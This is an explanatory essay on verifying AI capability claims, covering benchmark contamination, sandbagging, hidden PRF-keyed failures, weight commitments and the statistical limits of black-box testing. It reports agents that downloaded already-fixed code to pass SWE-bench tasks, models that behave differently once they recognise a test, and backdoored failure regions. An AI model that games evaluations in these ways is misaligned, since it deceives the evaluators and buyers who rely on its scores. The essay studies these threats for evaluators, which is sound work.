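# Making capability claims about AI systems trustworthy: restricted models, computational assumptions, weight commitments and live-traffic testing

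## What it means to vouch for an AI system's capability

A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system does, or does not do, a specified thing at a specified rate on a specified set of inputs. Suppliers make these claims about their products, and hospitals, auditors and regulators act on them when they buy, inspect or restrict the products. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with known answers. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a benchmark score covers a limited set of instances, while the claim concerns a much larger family of tasks. This gap matters more when the supplier may have built the system with the test in mind.

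### From a sales statement to a yes-or-no property

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a language model that reads a patient's record and assigns a billing code, the standard code that tells an insurer what the hospital treated. The supplier says the model assigns the correct code to at least 95% of the hospital's records.

Nobody could test that sentence as it stands. Which records? A month of routine outpatient visits is easier to code than a month of intensive care. Correct according to whom? And what exactly is the model? The same *weights* (the numbers that training sets) can produce different codes under a different prompt or with a different reference book to search, so the claim has to concern a whole *configuration*, meaning the weights together with the prompts, tools, memory, safeguards and numerical settings that go into running them. Suppose the parties settle these points.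 They write D for the mix of records that the hospital ordinarily produces, they let two senior coders decide what counts as correct, and they write s for the configuration. The claim is then a property φ that s either has or lacks:

φ(s) = 1 if Pr[s gives record x the correct code] ≥ 0.95, where x is a random draw from D; otherwise φ(s) = 0.

The probability covers the model's randomness as well as the draw, since a language model usually samples its words and may code the same record differently on two runs. Wu and colleagues set up the general case similarly. The system produces an output for each item, a judge scores it, and a capability is any quantity that depends only on how those scores are distributed over the tasks in question. The definition does not depend on how the system arrives at its answers, so a lookup table containing the right codes would have the capability as fully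 as a model with some grasp of medicine.

The *builder* makes or supplies the system and may want it to pass whether or not the claim is true. The *evaluator* tests the system and accepts or rejects the claim. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator has only *black-box queries*, meaning it submits a record and receives a code but cannot see the weights or the computation in between. Outside evaluators of the most advanced models can be in a similar position. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

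An *attestation* is evidence for a capability claim that a third party can check without taking the supplier's word. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents interact with one another, defines the term similarly. Other uses are looser. For example, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token* (Huang, 2025) proposes a format in which an AI agent's capabilities are listed as statements inside a security token. A digital signature on such a token shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the statement is true, so a supplier can sign an inflated score.

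An evaluator who works from samples will sometimes get the answer wrong. The *soundness error* is the probability of accepting a false claim, and the *completeness error* is the probability of rejecting a true one. Suppose the evaluator uses *fresh tests*, meaning 100 records drawn at random from D after the builder has fixed the model, and accepts the claim if at most five codes are wrong. A model whose true rate is exactly 95% then fails about 38% of the time. A model at 90% passes about 6% of the time, which may be tolerable, but a model at 94%, for which the claim is also false, passes about 44% of the time. More records help, but any sample size leaves some rates too close to 95% to distinguish from it. Evaluators therefore leave a margin. The test should accept a model at 95% and reject one at 90%, with no guarantee for rates in between. With 1,000 records and a limit of 75 wrong codes,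 both errors fall below 1% for that pair of rates.

### Average claims and every-input claims

The billing claim is an *average claim*, a claim about the success rate over a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues think people overlook that random sampling is valid for such claims as long as the draws are independent, with no assumption about the model's structure. A sample of 1,000 records is as informative about a network with a trillion weights as about a ten-line program.

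The guarantee applies only to D, though. A children's hospital has different patients and different codes, and a good rate in one place implies nothing in principle about the rate in the other. Wu and colleagues work out how many samples an evaluator needs to certify the rates in m environments at once. If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator needs on the order of m/ε² samples, where ε is the accuracy wanted for each rate, so testing them together doesn't reduce the total. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw records from a single common distribution and reweight the results for each hospital. This takes on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² draws, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and V measures how far the hospitals' record mixes lie from the best common distribution.

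The supplier might also claim that the model never reveals a patient's name. This is an *every-input claim*, a claim that a behaviour occurs on every input or on none. It is true only if Pr[s reveals a name on input x] is zero for every possible x, so a single bad input makes it false, however rare that input is. There are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000.

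If the evaluator runs a million random requests and no name appears, then with 95% confidence the leak rate on requests of that kind is below about three in a million. This is a strong claim about the average, but it gives the hospital no information about a request that someone crafts deliberately. The general reason, given by Wu and colleagues, is that if nothing limits what the model could be, then for any finite set of tests there is another model that gives the same answers on everything tested and different answers elsewhere. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) quantifies a related case, in which the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour are rare in testing and common in use.

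A hospital may decide to accept the weaker promise, for example that in ordinary use fewer than one reply in 100,000 contains a name. That is a reasonable claim and an evaluator can test it, but it gives little assurance against an attacker.

### "Can do" and "cannot do"

Claiming that a model can do something requires very different evidence from claiming that it can't. "This model can break into a hospital's network" is true if the model succeeds on at least one run with at least one prompt. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) treats capability as an existential property in this sense. One success is enough to establish the claim, provided it is real. A single correct billing code might be a lucky guess among ten plausible codes, or the model might have copied it from an example in the prompt. A working break-in on an unfamiliar network is much harder to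 attribute to luck or copying.

That leaves open how often the model succeeds and by what route. *A Policy Algebra* reserves the term "reliable capability" for reaching the goal by an admissible path, which excludes an agent that answers correctly after reading data it should not access. A billing model that found the right code by opening another patient's file would not meet this definition either, but a test that scores only the final code would count it as a success.

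"This model cannot break into a hospital's network" is a much stronger claim. It means that no prompt, tool or number of attempts would succeed. This is an every-input claim, so no list of failures, however long, can establish it. The evaluator may not have found the right prompt, or may have been unlucky. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 61% chance of failing 500 times in a row. The builder may also have trained the system to do badly under test, a practice called sandbagging. Even if the system could not do the task when tested, better tools or more computing time during use may later enable it to, without any change to its weights.

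A regulator who wants a testable claim that a system lacks a capability has to narrow it to a success rate, for example that the system, in a given configuration, succeeds less than 1% of the time on tasks drawn from a given set. Sampling can support this, but the claim is then only about average performance, not about what the system cannot do.

### Pseudorandom functions and hash commitments

Two ideas from cryptography come up repeatedly in this subject, one mainly as a threat and the other as a remedy.

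A *pseudorandom function* (PRF) is a function with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but its values look random to everyone else. Multiplying a number by 7 and keeping the last digit fails this test, because an observer who sees the values 7, 4 and 1 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 will soon guess that 4 gives 8. A truly random function is like a clerk who rolls a ten-sided die for each new number, writes down the result, and repeats it if the same number comes up again. No observer can predict the clerk's answer for a new number. A PRF imitates the clerk with a short formula and a key of, say, 128 bits. An observer who can question either one about any numbers in any order, but has only a realistic amount of computing time, can do at most negligibly better than a coin toss at telling them apart. Nobody has proved that PRFs exist, but cryptographers believe that they do,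 and everyday encryption depends on functions that seem to behave like them.

A dishonest builder could use a PRF to hide a failure. For example, the builder could make the billing model reveal a name whenever the PRF, applied to the text of a record, yields a number that ends in six zeros, which would happen for about one record in a million. The builder could use the key to find such records, but an evaluator with only black-box queries could do no better than try records one by one. The claim about names would be false, while the claim about billing codes would be almost unaffected because a fault on one record in a million is far below the 5% allowance.

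A *hash commitment* works like a sealed envelope. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. Suppose Ana wants to prove after a coin toss that she predicted the result. Before the toss, she writes "heads" followed by a long random string and publishes the hash of the whole line. Afterwards she shows the line, and anyone can check that its hash matches the one she published. The commitment is *binding* because Ana cannot, in any feasible time, find a second line that begins with "tails" and has the same hash. It is *hiding* because others cannot work out her prediction from the hash before she shows the line. Without the random string, they could hash "heads" and "tails" and see which one matched.

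A *weight commitment* applies the idea to a model. Before the evaluator draws the tests, the builder publishes a hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. If the builder swaps the weights after seeing the questions, the new ones won't match the hash. The hash doesn't show whether the weights are any good at billing.

### From grid services to Bilar's four strategies

The idea of testing a remote service instead of trusting its description predates large language models. In *Machine Learning Applications in Grid Computing* (1999), Cybenko, Jiang and Bilar looked at networks in which programs borrow data and computing services from distant machines, and a broker matches each request to a service by keywords such as "Fourier transform". They thought keywords were too coarse for this, because dozens of algorithms compute the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies,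 and these algorithms differ in the inputs they accept, the order of their outputs and their rounding errors.

Their remedy was *functional validation*. The client sends the service a series of challenges, compares the answers with those it expects, and commits to the service only if the answers are satisfactory. In the simplest version, the client already knows the right answers and rejects the service at the first wrong one. A bound from learning theory determines how many challenges the client needs.

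The client often does not know the right answers. *Matching Conflicts* (Cybenko and Jiang, 1999), a companion paper, suggests ways to test a provider anyway. A client that cannot invert a large matrix can still check someone else's inverse by multiplying it by the original and looking for the identity matrix. A client that buys weather forecasts can compare them with the weather that follows. The paper also considers a provider that charges for its answers and does not want to give them away in a test. Such a provider could return hashed answers, which the client compares with hashes of its own. The paper separates validation from certification because what is good enough for a certifying authority may not be good enough for the client. Likewise, a billing model certified on a national sample may not be good enough for a hospital with unusual patients.

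The descriptions have not become much more informative since. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) examines the protocols AI agents now use to find one another and call tools. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills. A caller can learn from the technical description how to invoke a skill, but not whether the call will succeed. Zhou (2026) goes further in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, claiming that no existing security layer can verify what an agent can do.

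Bilar returned to the problem in 2026 with *Three Regimes of Capability Attestation*, a position paper with proof sketches; its content is known through an online summary. The 1999 work had assumed that a service always gives the same answer and that its provider cooperates. Bilar drops both assumptions and distinguishes three settings. In the deterministic setting, each query yields a definite answer, and the number of tests needed depends on how rich the set of possible functions is. In the random but cooperative setting, answers vary from run to run but nobody tries to deceive, so the evaluator can take more samples and average them, as with the 1,000 billing records. In the random and adversarial setting, the builder has shaped the system with the test in mind and so controls how different an incapable system looks from a capable one. Bilar objects that evaluators use benchmarks, which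 suit the cooperative setting, in the adversarial one. His rule of thumb is that evaluators who did not train the system should assume the adversarial setting until something in the system's structure rules it out.

This is a rather severe description of suppliers. Most want to pass the test but also want a product that works, because customers leave if it does not. Much overstatement is probably sincere, too. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* studies agents that faithfully report mistaken beliefs about themselves. A supplier who sincerely believes a false 95% figure belongs in the cooperative setting, and fresh tests will usually expose the mistake. The rule makes more sense as a precaution for an evaluator who cannot tell sincere suppliers from insincere ones and would face serious consequences for guessing wrong.

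For the adversarial setting Bilar lists four strategies.

| Strategy | What it holds fixed | What it assumes | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model class | The set of functions the system could be, for instance through bounded depth and frozen weights | The system supplied really belongs to that set | Before deployment |
| Assume that the class cannot compute PRFs | The class of systems under consideration | No system in the class can hide failures behind a secret key; for rich architectures this is unproven | Before deployment |
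| Commit to a hash of the weights | The weights, before the evaluator draws the tests | Nobody can find other weights with the same hash, and the committed model is the one that answers | Before deployment, after the commitment |
| Test live traffic, the requests that real users send | The rule for choosing and scoring requests | Later requests resemble the ones tested, and someone can judge the answers | After deployment, with the system already in use |

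A buyer can combine these methods. The hospital could ask for a weight commitment before it signs, run its own fresh tests on the committed model, and keep checking a sample of real bills once the model is in use.

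## Why passing a known test does not establish the claim

A hospital that tests a billing model on 1,000 fresh records, and accepts it if at most 75 codes are wrong, will seldom mistake a 90% accurate model for a 95% accurate one. But if the hospital uses the same records for every supplier, the suppliers will know them after a few rounds. Proposition 1 in Bilar's position paper shows that passing a known test, however long, provides no evidence of a model's accuracy if its builder wants to cheat.

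### Bilar's Proposition 1

Let Q be the list, and let s₀ be a configuration for which the claim is true, so φ(s₀) = 1. A builder who knows Q can make a second configuration, s₁, that gives each code with the same probability as s₀ on records in Q but gives a wrong code on every other record.

If records outside Q make up more than 5% of the hospital's work, s₁ falls short of 95% and φ(s₁) = 0. But every answer the evaluator can collect from Q has the same distribution under s₀ and s₁. Even if the evaluator asks each question fifty times, or chooses the order based on earlier answers, they will accept s₁ exactly as often as s₀. The soundness error therefore equals one minus the completeness error. A rule that passes the good model 99% of the time also passes the bad one 99% of the time, so it does no better than accepting 99% of suppliers at random.

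Bilar states this proof in terms of a gap γ(s₀, s₁), the largest difference between the two configurations' answers on any single question. Statistical tests detect such a gap by collecting enough answers, but here the builder has made it zero on every question in the list. Asking more questions from the same list only narrows the confidence interval around a number that is irrelevant to the claim.

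The argument needs three conditions. First, the builder has to know the test items themselves. Knowing only D, the hospital's usual mix of records, is not enough, because a model that does badly on D will also do badly on a random draw from it. Second, the class of models has to contain s₁. Modern networks easily meet this condition, since a table of 1,000 short fingerprints and billing codes takes up some 20 kilobytes and a language model's weights take up gigabytes. Finally, the claim has to depend on inputs outside the list. Two-digit addition fails this condition because an evaluator can test all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

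A partial leak also weakens the test considerably. If the builder knows a fraction k of the items and the model's true success rate is r, the expected score is k + (1 − k)r. With half of the 1,000 records leaked, a model with a true success rate of 90% scores 95% on average. It stays within the limit of 75 wrong codes more than 99.9% of the time, compared with less than 1% when all the records are fresh.

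The same construction works for sandbagging. The builder makes s₁ fail on every listed task, as a harmless model would, but lets it succeed on all other tasks.

### Exposure without malice: SWE-bench Verified

If the test items are public, s₁ can arise unintentionally, because a model can learn the items from internet data during training.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers of leading models used as a standard measure from August 2024. Each problem comes from a real fault that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a repair. Hidden tests then check whether the repair works and whether it has broken anything else. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two defects in the benchmark,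 which push scores in opposite directions.

One defect was in the hidden tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not specify, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct fixes. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. Another 5.1% had other faults.

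These percentages are shares of the 138 hard problems and come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If passing those 82 required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. This ceiling is rough because the audit left out the easier problems and a lucky guess can pass a badly written test.

The other defect was that models had seen problems and their solutions in training. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that the project had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, and then added it.

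To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 was given the problem's identification number, its description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model graded how much task-specific information each model revealed, and the worst cases were checked again to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only an identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix almost word for word.

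This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but weak evidence of the extent. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen, so nobody can determine k in the formula above. A model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI does say that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew what the underspecified tests required. The models are clearly very different from s₁, which fails every problem not on the list. But a buyer can't tell from a score of 80% how much of that performance would carry over to their own code.

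A model can also gain marks by looking up answers during the test, even if it has no memory of the benchmark from training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents doing this on the same benchmark. It had given them internet access so that they could install the software a task required, and some used it to download newer versions of the project, in which someone had already fixed the fault.

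OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. Its probing of the newer set found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the tasks, and no model recited a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A test needs both items that models haven't seen and a sound marking scheme, because neither makes up for the lack of the other.

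### Rare failures under unknown tests

Fresh tests deal with exposure, because the builder has no known list of tests to prepare for. They are nearly all an evaluator needs to check a claim about average performance, but they will still miss a failure that is rare enough.

Suppose the model fails on a fraction ε of the inputs from which the evaluator draws. One random test misses the failure with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. This is never more than e^(−mε). To keep the chance of a miss below η, it is therefore enough that e^(−mε) ≤ η, which gives

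m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

Suppose a failure occurs once in a thousand inputs and the evaluator wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Then η is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 2.996, so the evaluator needs 2,996 tests. (The exact minimum is 2,995. The formula gives one more because the exponential slightly overstates the chance of a miss.) A 99% chance requires 4,606 tests. If the failure occurs once in a million inputs, a 95% chance requires about 3 million tests.

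Whether 3 million tests are practical depends on how the answers are checked. A program can search 3 million replies for patients' names overnight. A senior coder who needs one minute to judge each billing code would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. The formula also assumes that the model fails every time it receives a bad input. If it fails on only one in ten attempts, the effective failure rate is ε/10 and the evaluator needs ten times as many tests.

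These numbers are the chances of catching one failure of a given frequency, which is not enough to establish a claim about every input. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing can fail to settle such a claim even when the evaluator knows that the model is a circuit of limited size.

### When failures are rare in testing and common in use

The count above uses a single rate ε, as if users sent the same inputs as the evaluator. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava, analyzes the case where their inputs differ. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows.

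Srivastava models the system as having a hidden switch. For most inputs the switch is off, and the unsafe system gives exactly the same answers as a safe one. For inputs in a *trigger region* the switch is on, and the system behaves worse. The evaluator has to estimate the *deployment risk*, the average loss in real use, from black-box queries alone.

Suppose that an evaluator tests the billing model on a national sample in which one record in 10,000 concerns severe burns, but the buyer runs a burns unit, where one record in five does. The model handles ordinary records well but severe-burn records very badly.

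| Symbol | Meaning | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of tests | 1,000 |
| ε | Probability that a test input falls in the trigger region | 0.0001 |
| δ | Probability that an input in real use falls in it | 0.2 |
| ℓ₀ | Average loss outside the region (here, the share of wrong codes) | 0.02 |
| ℓ₁ | Average loss inside the region | 0.92 |
| L | The difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ | 0.9 |

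This model gets 20% of codes wrong at the burns unit (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.02), whereas a model without this weakness would get 2% wrong.

A *passive* evaluator draws the m tests at random from the national sample. With probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, none of them concerns burns. The good model and the bad one then produce answers with the same distribution, so the evaluator has no basis for giving them different estimates. But the true risks are 2% and 20%, and whatever figure the evaluator names, its distances from those two values add up to at least 18 percentage points. Srivastava's bound puts this generally. For any method of estimation, the expected absolute error on at least one of the two models is at least

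(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

In the example this is 0.045 × 0.905, or about 4 percentage points. The argument above supports a bound twice as large, with δL/2 in place of δL/4. The published bound is smaller because its proof first turns the estimate into a choice between two models, which loses a factor of two. Either way, the evaluator may report a 2% error rate for a model that gets 20% of codes wrong.

A sensible evaluator would ask where the model is going to be used and then send it some burns records, and the passive bound does not limit an evaluator who does this. An *adaptive* evaluator may choose each input freely, based on all the answers so far, and need not keep to the national sample. To limit such an evaluator, Srivastava has to hide the trigger region somewhere that medical knowledge would not suggest.

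The construction assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, using a randomly chosen hash function, and puts the input in the region if its number is below ε. The function comes from a family with a special property: for any m different inputs, the m numbers are independent of one another. So the first hundred answers, if none of them shows a failure, contain no hint about where to look next. Each new question has probability ε of landing in the region however cleverly the evaluator chose it, and m questions have at most probability mε of landing there even once. The rest of the argument runs much as before, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

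(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same m, ε and L, this comes to about 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points. It is about 2,000 times smaller than the passive figure because ε replaces δ.

The reason for the change is simple. A region that somebody scatters at random over all possible inputs is hidden from the evaluator, but it is also scattered at random with respect to the users. Whatever users ask about, on average only a fraction ε of their requests will fall into it. The two models therefore differ in deployment risk by about εL, and nobody can be wrong by much about a difference that small. (The argument does need users' requests to be spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can try. Free text satisfies this easily.)

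The adaptive bound is fairly reassuring for a claim about average performance, because a region that no evaluator can find by skill, and that no one steers users into, hardly affects the average. Such a region matters more for claims about every input, or where a single failure would be serious. If a service handles ten million requests a day and ε = 0.0001, about a thousand of them would still fall in the region.

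Users will constantly hit a region of inputs that testers cannot find only if someone directs their requests there. Srivastava shows that the holder of a secret key could do this, but the result depends on a cryptographic assumption related to pseudorandom functions. If no one is directing requests, a large gap between ε and δ usually has a cause that an evaluator can discover by asking how the buyer plans to use the system.

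Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the unsafe model is a perfect copy of the safe one outside the region. Training rarely produces such an exact match. A model that has learnt little about burns will probably also make a few odd mistakes on scalds and frostbite, which an alert evaluator can follow up. Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive testing does better than random sampling on more ordinary classes of model, though it would be surprising if it didn't.

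### Does it help to have trained the system oneself?

Bilar's rule of thumb about systems that the evaluator did not train also allows a buyer who did train the system to treat it as cooperative and rely on ordinary sampling.

Training a system yourself does remove some reasons to distrust its test results. A hospital that trains its own billing model has no supplier trying to make a sale, and no one on its staff gains from a secret table of test records. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* distinguishes the AI under evaluation from whoever is upstream of it, and places the strategic behaviour upstream, where the evaluator often cannot see it. The hospital can see what happens upstream because it knows the data, the objective and the people involved.

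But the same passage mentions selection pressures as well as strategic reasoning, and honest people apply those pressures too. Suppose the hospital trains twenty versions of its model, tests them all on the same 100 records and keeps the best. If every version has a true success rate of 94% and their mistakes are independent, the winner will score about 98%. The hospital has not cheated, but it chose the model after seeing the test results, so the winner's score is partly luck. Testing the winner on new records, drawn after the choice, would remove this bias.

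GPT-5.2 is a harder case for Bilar's criterion. OpenAI trained and evaluated the model, so by that criterion it could treat the model as cooperative, but the benchmark results were unreliable because the model had learnt from material containing the answers. Few buyers are even in OpenAI's position. Most organisations that say they have trained a model have adjusted one that another company trained on data they have never seen, so they can't give a simple yes or no when asked whether they trained it.

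The rule also does not cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. This can happen even if the supplier is honest. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so if the scored episodes look different from ordinary use, a model may learn to behave differently in each, possibly without the developer knowing. Evaluators have measured current models recognising tests. In Srivastava's terms, the switch is then "this does not look like a test", which is off for nearly every input from the evaluator and on for nearly every input from a user. That makes ε close to zero and δ close to one, which is where the passive bound is worst.

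*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, an economics paper from the Global Priorities Institute, treats the AI itself as a strategic party and analyses a principal who tests it before handing over a task. The paper finds that with enough tests, the principal can screen the AI or discipline its later behaviour as well as desired. But if the principal cannot commit in advance to how it will act on the results, testing helps only when the AI has imperfect recall, meaning roughly that it cannot remember whether it has faced such a task before. A developer can arrange this more easily than an outside buyer can, by controlling what the system remembers between sessions and by making tests resemble real work.

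Probably the best argument for Bilar's rule is that whoever trained a system has more access to it. They can usually search the training data for test items, erase the system's memory and examine its internal computations, for example with a *probe*, a small program that tries to read from those computations whether the hidden switch is on. A probe's usefulness depends on its accuracy, which can be measured only on examples where someone already knows the state of the switch. Someone who trained the system but does none of these checks is not much better placed than someone who bought it.

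## Restricting the model class

Bilar proposes restricting the *model class*, the set of input-output functions that the system could be. The parties agree on a small class, and the evaluator checks that the system belongs to it. This restriction works because the cheating model in Bilar's Proposition 1 has to store the answers it has memorised. A simple scorecard can store almost none, whereas a language model can store many, so a builder who may supply only a scorecard has little choice but to supply one that works if it is to pass a long enough test.

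### How a small class defeats a known test

Suppose the hospital wants only a yes or no on whether the treatment in each record qualifies for a surcharge. The supplier offers a scorecard that adds up points for 99 features of the record, such as the patient's age and the length of stay, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. The builder chooses the points for each feature and the threshold, which makes 100 numbers in total.

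Suppose first that each number has to fit into 8 bits. The class then contains at most 2^800 scorecards. Any particular scorecard that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the hospital's records will get m random records all right with probability at most e^(−mε), as in the earlier count for rare failures. The chance that at least one bad scorecard in the class does so is at most 2^800 times as large. For a class of N functions, keeping this chance below δ requires

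m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this comes to about 11,200 records. The builder may study all of them before choosing the points, and the guarantee still holds because it covers every scorecard in the class at once. If the builder has to fix the model before the draw, N is 1 and the formula gives 93 records, with no mistakes allowed.

If the points can be any real numbers, the class is infinite, so the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replaces ln N. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, a rule that answers yes above some cut-off age has VC dimension 1. It can label any one patient either way, but for two patients of different ages it can never say yes to the younger and no to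 the older. Scorecards with 99 features have VC dimension 100. On m inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d different patterns of answers once m exceeds d, where e is about 2.718. When m is much larger than d, this is far fewer than the 2^m possible patterns, and it roughly takes the place of N above.

Blumer and co-authors derived a sample size from this in 1989, and Cybenko and colleagues used their result ten years later for testing remote services. For a class of VC dimension d, it is enough to have

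m ≥ max{ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) }

records drawn at random from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that answers all m correctly is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of D. For d = 100, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the second term is the larger one. It equals 16,000 × 8.02, or about 128,000 records.

The guarantee holds only if the records are a random draw from D, the parties settle the class before the draw, and the model makes no mistakes on the list. If the parties allow some mistakes, the required number of records grows with d/ε² instead of d/ε.

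At a minute per record, a senior coder would need about a year to label 128,000 records, but the hospital could publish the set and use it for every supplier who stays within the class. Labelling 93 fresh records for each supplier would take less work until there had been nearly 1,400 suppliers. The published set is therefore mainly useful where fresh tests are impossible, for instance because a standards body has to publish its test. The figure of 128,000 is also pessimistic, since the same scorecards with 8-bit points needed only 11,200 records.

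Cybenko and colleagues did not find the bound practical either. They wrote that the VC dimension is hard to compute for generic problems and that the resulting sample is usually very large. They instead used a simpler calculation for a service with a fixed success rate, which requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) correct answers in a row, or 922 for the same error and confidence. Even this is ten times as many as necessary, because the inequality behind it also covers services that make mistakes during the test.

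### Why the bound is useless for a billion weights

Neural networks have much larger VC dimensions than scorecards. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) summarises known bounds for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The largest VC dimension of such networks with W weights in L layers is between a constant times WL log(W/L) and a constant times WL log W. A deep network can therefore shatter many more inputs than it has weights.

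For a network with a billion weights, d is a billion if we generously ignore the depth and the logarithm. Blumer's formula then requires about 1.3 trillion records for an error of 5%. Running that many tests at a thousand a second would take 40 years, and someone would also have to supply the correct answers. If the constants are near 1, including thirty layers and the logarithm would multiply the number of records by several hundred.

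Yang and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some transformers reach order LW log(TW/L). Their proof replaces the usual attention mechanism, which spreads its weight smoothly over the input, with one that picks out the highest-scoring positions, because the smooth version can imitate units whose VC dimension grows considerably faster.

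These results allow weights of unlimited precision, but computers store each weight in a finite number of bits. A billion 16-bit weights can take at most 2^(16 billion) combinations of values, so the formula for finite classes applies. It gives about 220 billion records, which is a better bound but no more useful in practice.

A sharper theorem would not remove the dependence on d. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) restates a classical lower bound which says that, for any learning method, there are a distribution and a target function in the class for which the learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Ordinary training needs far fewer examples on ordinary data, which is why language models work. But the evaluator wants a guarantee against a builder who may choose the weights in any way, and good behaviour under ordinary training does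 not provide one. The evaluator could instead limit the size of the weights rather than their number. Yang and colleagues mention earlier bounds of this kind that do not depend on input length, although one of them grows exponentially with depth.

### A small class can still hide one bad input

So far the claim has been about an average. A claim about every input is much harder, even for the smallest classes.

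*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the class of functions that output yes on exactly one of the 2^n strings of n bits. This class has VC dimension 1 because it can label any single input either way, but no function in it outputs yes on two inputs. Adding the function that always outputs no leaves the dimension at 1.

Let "yes" mean that the billing model reveals a patient's name. By Blumer's formula, about 1,300 random tests without a leak establish, with 99% confidence, that the model leaks on at most 5% of inputs. This holds even if the builder knows the tests. But to find out whether the model *ever* leaks, an evaluator can only try inputs one by one. If only one n-bit input causes a leak, the chance of finding it within k different queries is k/2^n, so finding it for certain takes about 2^n queries. For n = 128,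 a machine that had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered about a trillionth of them.

A small VC dimension limits how many different patterns of answers the model class can produce on a test set, but it doesn't limit how rare a failure can be. It therefore helps support claims about average performance but does little to support claims about every input.

For some classes, such as the parity functions that Wu and colleagues mention, random tests do settle a claim about every input. A parity function on n bits outputs yes if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one passes 20 random queries with a probability of about one in a million. Knowing the queries helps a builder little, because although there are 2^128 parity functions on 128 bits, 148 random queries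 make it similarly unlikely that any wrong one fits them all.

The VC dimension of this class is 128, much larger than that of the one-input functions, for which testing is hopeless. Testing works here because a parity function that is wrong on even one input is wrong on many. An evaluator who wants to use testing to support a claim about every input would need a class with this property. Neural networks lack it, because a builder can add a few units that change the answer to a single input and leave every other answer as it was.

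### The lower bound for circuits

Wu and colleagues show that limiting a system's size does not help for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, even though a small system has little room for elaborate tricks. Their circuits take n bits and return one bit, with 1 meaning a failure. The evaluator has black-box access and wants to estimate how many of the 2^n inputs cause a failure.

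Their theorem can be stated as follows. There is a constant c > 0 such that for every sufficiently large n and every size s ≥ cn, the following holds for any number of queries T(n) and any tolerance M(s) with

T(n) · (2M(s) + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

No evaluator who makes at most T(n) queries can, for every circuit of size at most s, estimate the number of failures to within M(s) with probability at least 2/3. This holds even if the evaluator uses randomness and chooses each query based on earlier answers.

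The order of these conditions matters. For each evaluator there is a circuit that defeats them, but the circuit may differ between evaluators, so no single model has to fool everyone.

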